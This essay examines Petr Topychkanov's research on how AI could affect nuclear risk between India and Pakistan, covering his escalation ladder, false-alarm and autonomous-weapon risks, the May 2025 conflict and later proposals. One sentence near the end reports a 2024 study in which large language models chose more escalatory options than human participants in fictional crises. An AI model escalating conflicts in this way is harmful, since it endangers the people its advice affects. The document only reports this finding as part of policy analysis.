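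AI was one of many topics. Indian and Pakistani experts feared that AI, autonomy and hypersonic weapons would change surveillance and command and control and leave less time to react. They were partly concerned about technology spreading from the competition between China and the United States.

In a second paper, *Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures*, Saalman and Topychkanov (2021) collected remedies proposed by experts. SIPRI summarises these in three groups: talks about doctrine and joint assessments of threats; hotlines, advance notice and lower alert levels; and measures on strategic technologies. They acknowledged a view that years of such efforts had produced "CBM fatigue" in the region. The project also included a video series and a workshop with 80 participants, and Saalman and Topychkanov edited a volume of essays on reducing nuclear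 risk in South Asia.

Topychkanov discussed the April report on a podcast by the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation. In *Has the Spread of Nuclear Weapons Added to Global Stability?*, released on 27 April 2021, he argued that nuclear weapons had made conventional warfare in South Asia less intense. This view is more favourable to the weapons than his 2011 paper, but compatible with it. The Kargil war, for instance, stayed limited, but foreign pressure and the losses a larger war would bring also encouraged restraint, so it is harder to show that nuclear weapons were the reason. A less intense war could also still involve the accidents and miscalculations that had worried him before. He also spoke about AI's effect on warfare and whether China, Britain and France might join arms control talks.

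### Since his return to Moscow

There is no known article, interview or broadcast by Topychkanov about AI from after 2021, whether under "Petr", "Peter" (the spelling IMEMO uses in English) or his Russian name. He may have discussed AI in a Russian journal or on a programme that left no searchable record. But little public work by him is known since 2022, and the items whose subject is known are about other topics.

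He has appeared on Russian television several times. IMEMO's *Peter Topychkanov* (2023) records that he was a guest on the morning programme of Zvezda, the defence ministry's channel, on 25 January 2023, but does not mention what he talked about. IMEMO's *Publications in Mass Media* lists an appearance on another channel, RTVI, ten days later.

He appeared on RTVI again on 6 February 2026, the day after New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American strategic weapons, expired. According to IMEMO's *Peter Topychkanov and Maria Khorolskaya in "New Results" program on RTVI TV* (2026), he said that anxiety about the treaty's end was leading non-nuclear states to put pressure on nuclear-armed ones. Such pressure has achieved little so far; no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

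The PIR Center issued Topychkanov's most recent publication in English, *Interaction on Nuclear Nonproliferation in South Asia*, in 2025, after a crisis between India and Pakistan that April, but he had written it earlier for one of the centre's collective books. Bogdanov, Dobreva and nine colleagues wrote *Strategic Review 2025* (2026), a Russian survey that Arbatov edited and IMEMO co-published. The group includes Stefanovich but not Topychkanov. Stefanovich has kept writing about technology, most recently in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025).

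SIPRI still says Topychkanov works on how new technologies affect strategic stability, although his profile does not list AI among his specialities. The institute has continued its work on AI and nuclear weapons with other authors. A background paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh (SIPRI, 2024) covers the technical and logistical obstacles that could slow adoption, and a further paper on AI and nuclear risk (SIPRI, 2025) cites the 2020 report.

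## What did he conclude about AI and nuclear risk in South Asia, and has it held up?

In 2020 Topychkanov thought that AI was unlikely to cause a nuclear war in South Asia in the foreseeable future, but that it could make an unstable region even less predictable. He worried mostly about false alarms and about autonomous weapons that an opponent might mistake for the start of a nuclear attack. The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan more closely matched his older fears, about uncertainty over warhead types and very short warning times, and is much weaker evidence about AI.

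Topychkanov set out these views in the SIPRI volume on South Asia that he edited. Its conclusions mostly summarise the views of the seven other contributors, so chapter 6, on strategic stability, is the best guide to his own. He adopted SIPRI's broad definition of AI, which covers any computing techniques that solve problems only people could solve before. "Military AI" in the volume therefore ranges from target-recognition software that air-defence systems have used for decades to weapons that nobody had yet built.

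### A comparison with the cold war

Topychkanov began with six features that the scholar James A. Russell had identified in the Soviet–American rivalry. Both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and that a nuclear war would destroy them. They negotiated limits on their arsenals, and each had enough secure weapons to retaliate. They could talk during a crisis, they agreed on confidence-building measures, and they accepted that they could deal with each other while remaining rivals.

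As in 2011, Topychkanov found that India and Pakistan both feared mutual destruction but had no agreed limits on their arsenals. Officials he interviewed in both capitals in October 2011 told him that each country had a fair idea of what the other could build, and that neither wanted an arms race because both needed only a minimum deterrent. Their statements were more than eight years old when he published them, and he himself wrote in the introduction that both countries were expanding their stockpiles.

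His account of Pakistan also changed. In 2012 he wrote that neither Pakistan nor India wanted limits on its weapons. In 2020 he wrote that Pakistan would like a nuclear arms control agreement and that India, which worried more about China, was unlikely to seek one. His later account is closer to what Pakistani experts had been saying all along.

He thought the situation was slightly better for communication and CBMs, and listed four agreements:

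- **1988:** a promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities
- **2005:** a fibre-optic link for the hotline between the two directors general of military operations
- **2005:** advance notice of missile tests
- **2007:** measures to reduce the risk of nuclear accidents and unauthorised use

None of the four provides for verification. India and Pakistan had a chance to add to them during their talks of 2004–2008, but India froze the talks after the terrorist attack on Mumbai.

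According to Topychkanov, specialists on the region agreed that neither government would start a nuclear war on purpose, but disagreed about whether one could start unintentionally. Pessimists cited repeated confrontations and poorly developed control and warning systems. Optimists noted that both countries kept their nuclear forces at low readiness in peacetime. The optimists' argument has since weakened. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that India may now occasionally keep a few warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime. Saima Aman Sial, who wrote the 2020 volume's chapter on Pakistan, expected Pakistan's planned sea-based weapons to have a similar effect, because a crew at sea cannot store its warheads elsewhere.

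### The escalation ladder

Topychkanov used an escalation ladder, a model of a crisis as a series of steps, to work out where AI might matter. He took the steps from a 2011 study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency and added a role for AI at each one.

| Step | What happens | What AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disagreement and rivalry | Manoeuvres and military signals before a crisis | Autonomous surveillance helps leaders judge the opponent's actions; deploying dual-capable weapons, including autonomous ones, sends a signal |
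| 2. "Hot" warfare | Covert operations or surgical strikes | Surveillance supports the operations; combat drones play a key part in attacks |
| 3. Conventional war | Mobilisation and a precautionary nuclear alert | The same, with more reliance on early warning and strategic command systems |
| 4. Major conventional war | Complete mobilisation, air strikes on military targets and a full nuclear alert | The same as at step 3 |
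| 5. Nuclear use | Anything from a demonstration shot to all-out strikes | Early warning, missile defence, nuclear command and control and any autonomous nuclear weapons are all in full use |

AI has a supporting role at most steps of this ladder. Topychkanov saw no decisive role for fully automated nuclear command in China, India or Pakistan in the foreseeable future. But his steps show how the same technology can become more dangerous as a crisis worsens. A surveillance system that misreads a troop movement causes a diplomatic problem at step 1, while a similar mistake at step 4 reaches leaders whose nuclear forces are on full alert.

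He warned that a real crisis might not follow the steps in order. In earlier crises, India and Pakistan may have sent nuclear signals at or before the second step. Some experts also feared that one side would use short-range nuclear weapons early in a war.

### Two immediate risks

The first of the two risks that Topychkanov considered more immediate was a false alarm from immature surveillance, early-warning or missile-defence systems. Suppose that India and Pakistan have been fighting for several days and have put their nuclear forces on alert. A new Pakistani warning system, untested in a real attack, reports ballistic missiles coming from India. Malinda Meegoda, a Sri Lankan contributor to Topychkanov's volume, put missile flight times in the region at under ten minutes. If the system needs two minutes to classify the threat and officers need another two to reach the country's leaders,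 they have less than six minutes to decide. The leaders may lose many of their weapons if they wait and the report is true, but they will have started a nuclear war if they fire and it is false.

Even a warning system that is usually right can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly raises the alarm for 1 per cent of harmless events. If one event in 1,000 is an attack, then 100,000 events will include 100 attacks, 99 of which set off the alarm. But 999 harmless events will set it off too, so about ten alarms in eleven will be false. Operators therefore need time to check each alarm, and Topychkanov thought that South Asia's geography left them no time to do so.

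His argument has two weak points. In peacetime, neither country could have answered a false alarm with nuclear weapons straight away, because of the separate storage he had described in 2011. The danger he described therefore begins around step 3 of his ladder, once forces are on alert. He also called the risk immediate, though he admitted that some of the systems involved might be decades away. India was only beginning to work on early warning from space.

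The second risk he identified was from dual-capable autonomous platforms, such as drones or unmanned submarines. If one country deployed them, a neighbour might fear a surprise nuclear attack. India and Pakistan had already faced a version of this problem in February 2019, when both used dual-capable combat aircraft in a crisis. Autonomy could make it worse, because an opponent would have to guess both what the machine was carrying and how much control anyone had over it.

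Topychkanov applied a similar argument to disputed borders in the volume's conclusions. Kulshrestha, the retired admiral, had suggested in his chapter that India could guard them with "robotic sentinels" that respond to threats. These would spare Indian soldiers, but Topychkanov thought Pakistan or China might see the deployment as aggression or preparation for an attack.

### The benefits, and who should be in charge

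Topychkanov also thought that AI could reduce nuclear risk. Software that interprets satellite images could help China, India and Pakistan understand one another's movements. He suggested an agreement on cooperative aerial monitoring like the 1992 Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. He thought AI could also make nuclear arsenals safer and help verify agreements. He considered all this technically feasible but did not expect the three governments to attempt it soon. Open Skies has since lost its most important members. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia followed a year later.

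Topychkanov wanted political goals to determine nuclear policy. He argued that a state should settle on goals that all its main parties accept, and then adopt only the weapons that serve them. He thought India and Pakistan were far from this because their doctrines were so unclear. Manpreet Sethi, an Indian nuclear specialist, later made much the same point in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (2026), arguing that people should guide the pace and direction of technology rather than let its possibilities lead them. The advice is sensible but hard to follow in a rivalry, where one side's new weapon can put the other's settled goals out of reach.

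### Should states ban autonomous weapons?

Contributors to the 2020 volume disagreed most about remedies. Yanitra Kumaraguru, a law lecturer in Colombo who coordinated the Sri Lankan arm of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wanted an international ban on developing, producing or using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Her reasons were mainly moral and legal. She argued that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life and would struggle with judgements that are hard even for soldiers, such as whether a child who picks up a gun from the roadside has become a combatant. She added that if a machine kills unlawfully, it is unclear whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander should be held responsible. She also wanted to ban weapons whose operators merely approve a machine's suggestions without understanding the situation.

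Topychkanov thought that a ban on developing and producing lethal autonomous weapon systems would appeal to neither India nor Pakistan. He objected that nobody had explained how to verify such a ban, and that states had never controlled a nuclear technology while it was still in research and development. He proposed that the two countries start instead by discussing their doctrines, with a specific focus on military AI, and being more open about their research projects.

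His historical point is true of nuclear arms control, but LAWS are not nuclear weapons. The 1995 protocol that banned blinding laser weapons in advance was a closer precedent for Kumaraguru. The objection about verification is more serious, since a weapon can look the same whether a person or a program selects its targets. But Topychkanov himself noted that the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons had begun without full verification, and he suggested partial measures, such as giving notice of deployments and limiting LAWS to agreed locations. The four CBMs he listed had no verification either.

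He was probably wrong to treat India and Pakistan alike. Pakistan had called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations as early as 2013. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, describes Pakistan as one of the more vocal supporters of binding limits on these weapons, while India resists categorical bans and prefers flexible norms. Pakistan may support limits partly because India has more money to spend on such weapons. Even so, a negotiator would have had to persuade only India.

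### Military AI in the region since 2020

When Topychkanov wrote, India's progress in military AI was modest and Pakistan's was hard to see. India's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics had worked on military uses for about two decades, but neither Indian contributor could name a product of the centre directly related to nuclear forces. Sial described a "fully automated" system that keeps Pakistani leaders informed around the clock about their strategic weapons. She thought Pakistan was unlikely to let AI decide on a launch.

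This picture is now out of date for conventional forces. By March 2026, according to Khan, the Indian armed forces had automated air-defence networks, AI-assisted surveillance and counter-drone systems. They had also tested loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Pakistan's air force had set up AI research centres, and in February 2026 it completed an AI-enabled exercise in which crewed aircraft operated with strike drones.

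Nuclear forces have changed less, as far as outsiders can tell. According to Khan, AI was not yet running nuclear launch systems in either country. India has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy long-range early-warning radars, which could eventually allow it to launch its missiles before an attack lands. But Su, Wan and colleagues found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that AI had "not yet been directly associated" with such efforts. The risk Topychkanov described, a false alarm from an AI-based warning system, is therefore still mostly in the future.

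### The conflict of May 2025

In May 2025 India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistani military bases. One strike hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near the centres from which Pakistan commands its nuclear forces. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was carrying a nuclear warhead. The figure comes from one political adviser, who had reason to stress the danger. If it is even roughly right, Pakistan had far less time than the few minutes that Topychkanov and Meegoda had in mind.

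Matt Korda, a nuclear weapons researcher at SIPRI, said that "strikes on nuclear-related military infrastructure and third-party disinformation" had together risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis. ThePrint quoted him under a headline that made a stronger claim, *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025). A year later, SIPRI noted that the bases India attacked probably had nuclear-related roles, but that both sides had taken steps to avoid escalation. The 1988 agreement gave the bases little protection because it covers installations such as reactors and fuel plants.

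The conflict supports Topychkanov's warning that a crisis might not follow the steps of his ladder in order. India attacked air bases, a step 4 action, in a brief conflict that both governments were trying to contain. The conflict also supports what he wrote about geography and time.

The strike on Nur Khan does not confirm either of the two immediate risks he identified. Pakistan faced a real missile with an unknown warhead, not a false alarm. Topychkanov had described almost exactly this danger in 2012, with the roles reversed, when he wrote that India would have difficulty telling what a Pakistani missile was carrying. That work, which was not about AI, anticipated the most frightening moment of 2025 better than his chapter on AI did.

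Su and colleagues state that the BrahMos missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition, but they rely on an article from the Center for International Strategic Studies, a think tank in Islamabad, which is weak evidence about an Indian weapon. Even if the claim is true, the strike was dangerous because of where the missiles were going and what they might have been carrying, and both would have been the same with ordinary guidance. AI may matter more in the aftermath of the conflict. Su and colleagues think the short warning gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI to speed up its response.

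The case for AI's involvement in the disinformation is stronger. Sial had warned in 2020 about deepfakes, convincing images or recordings made by AI, and cited the crisis after the 2019 attack on Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, as an example of how manipulated information can lead to escalation. Topychkanov replied that it was still unclear who would want to provoke a war between nuclear-armed states by such means. Some participants in SIPRI's Colombo workshop had doubted that terrorists would use AI in this way.

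Korda's phrase "third-party" refers to a source outside the two governments, but he did not name anyone or mention AI. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Wan (2026) examined how operations in cyberspace, outer space and the information domain can lead to nuclear use in new ways. According to The Tribune (2026), an Indian newspaper, Wan found that AI-generated disinformation had spread during the May 2025 conflict, which could have "easily spiralled". The finding suggests that Topychkanov's question was too narrow, because people may spread false reports in a war for attention, money or partisan reasons without wanting to provoke anything. It does not establish that a fake influenced any military decision.

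The conflict was also the first between India and Pakistan known to have included cyber operations, according to Asianet Newsable's (2026) report on SIPRI's yearbook. Meegoda had considered autonomous cyberweapons a more immediate concern than an arms race in other autonomous weapons, because a state might blame its rival for an attack by someone else. It is not publicly known whether any of the cyber operations in 2025 were autonomous.

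### Later research

Researchers now pay more attention to AI outside nuclear forces than Topychkanov did in 2020. In his volume, Maaike Verbruggen, a researcher in Brussels, had already argued that AI in conventional weapons and surveillance could help a state find and destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer developed this argument in a 2025 paper for SIPRI. They expected large and varied arsenals to survive such threats in the near term, but thought that smaller ones, such as India's and Pakistan's, might become more vulnerable.

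Sethi is somewhat more reassuring. She agrees that AI can unsettle deterrence by threatening hidden weapons and command systems, by rushing decisions and by making a rival look stronger than it is. But she argues that an attacker can never be certain of destroying every weapon, and that even a small chance of retaliation may deter it. This is a good reason to think AI will not lead India or Pakistan into a planned first strike. Her argument applies less to the danger that worried Topychkanov, that a frightened government might launch its weapons because it believes it is already under attack.

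Chernavskikh and Palayer also discuss software that recommends what a commander should do, which Topychkanov's chapters do not cover. They cite a 2024 study in which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, often chose more escalatory options than human participants in fictional crises. The models in that study are now several generations old, so the result may not apply to current ones. Their other concern, which Horowitz had raised in discussing Petrov, is less likely to become outdated: officers may stop questioning a machine.

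The proposed remedies have become more specific. Topychkanov wanted China, India and Pakistan to discuss AI as part of a wide dialogue on strategic stability. Khan suggests smaller steps for India and Pakistan alone, including a hotline for drone incidents and a rule that automated air defences must get a second confirmation before they widen their list of targets during an unclear alert. Sethi wants every nuclear-armed state to keep its launch commands physically separate from its warning and decision-support systems. She accepts that nobody could verify this, but argues that each government would benefit from doing it even if others did not.

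So far there has been more progress on principles than on such measures. In 2024 Pakistan endorsed an international blueprint on military AI that calls for human control over nuclear decisions. In India, Su and colleagues found a similar discussion among retired officers and academics, but not yet at an official level.
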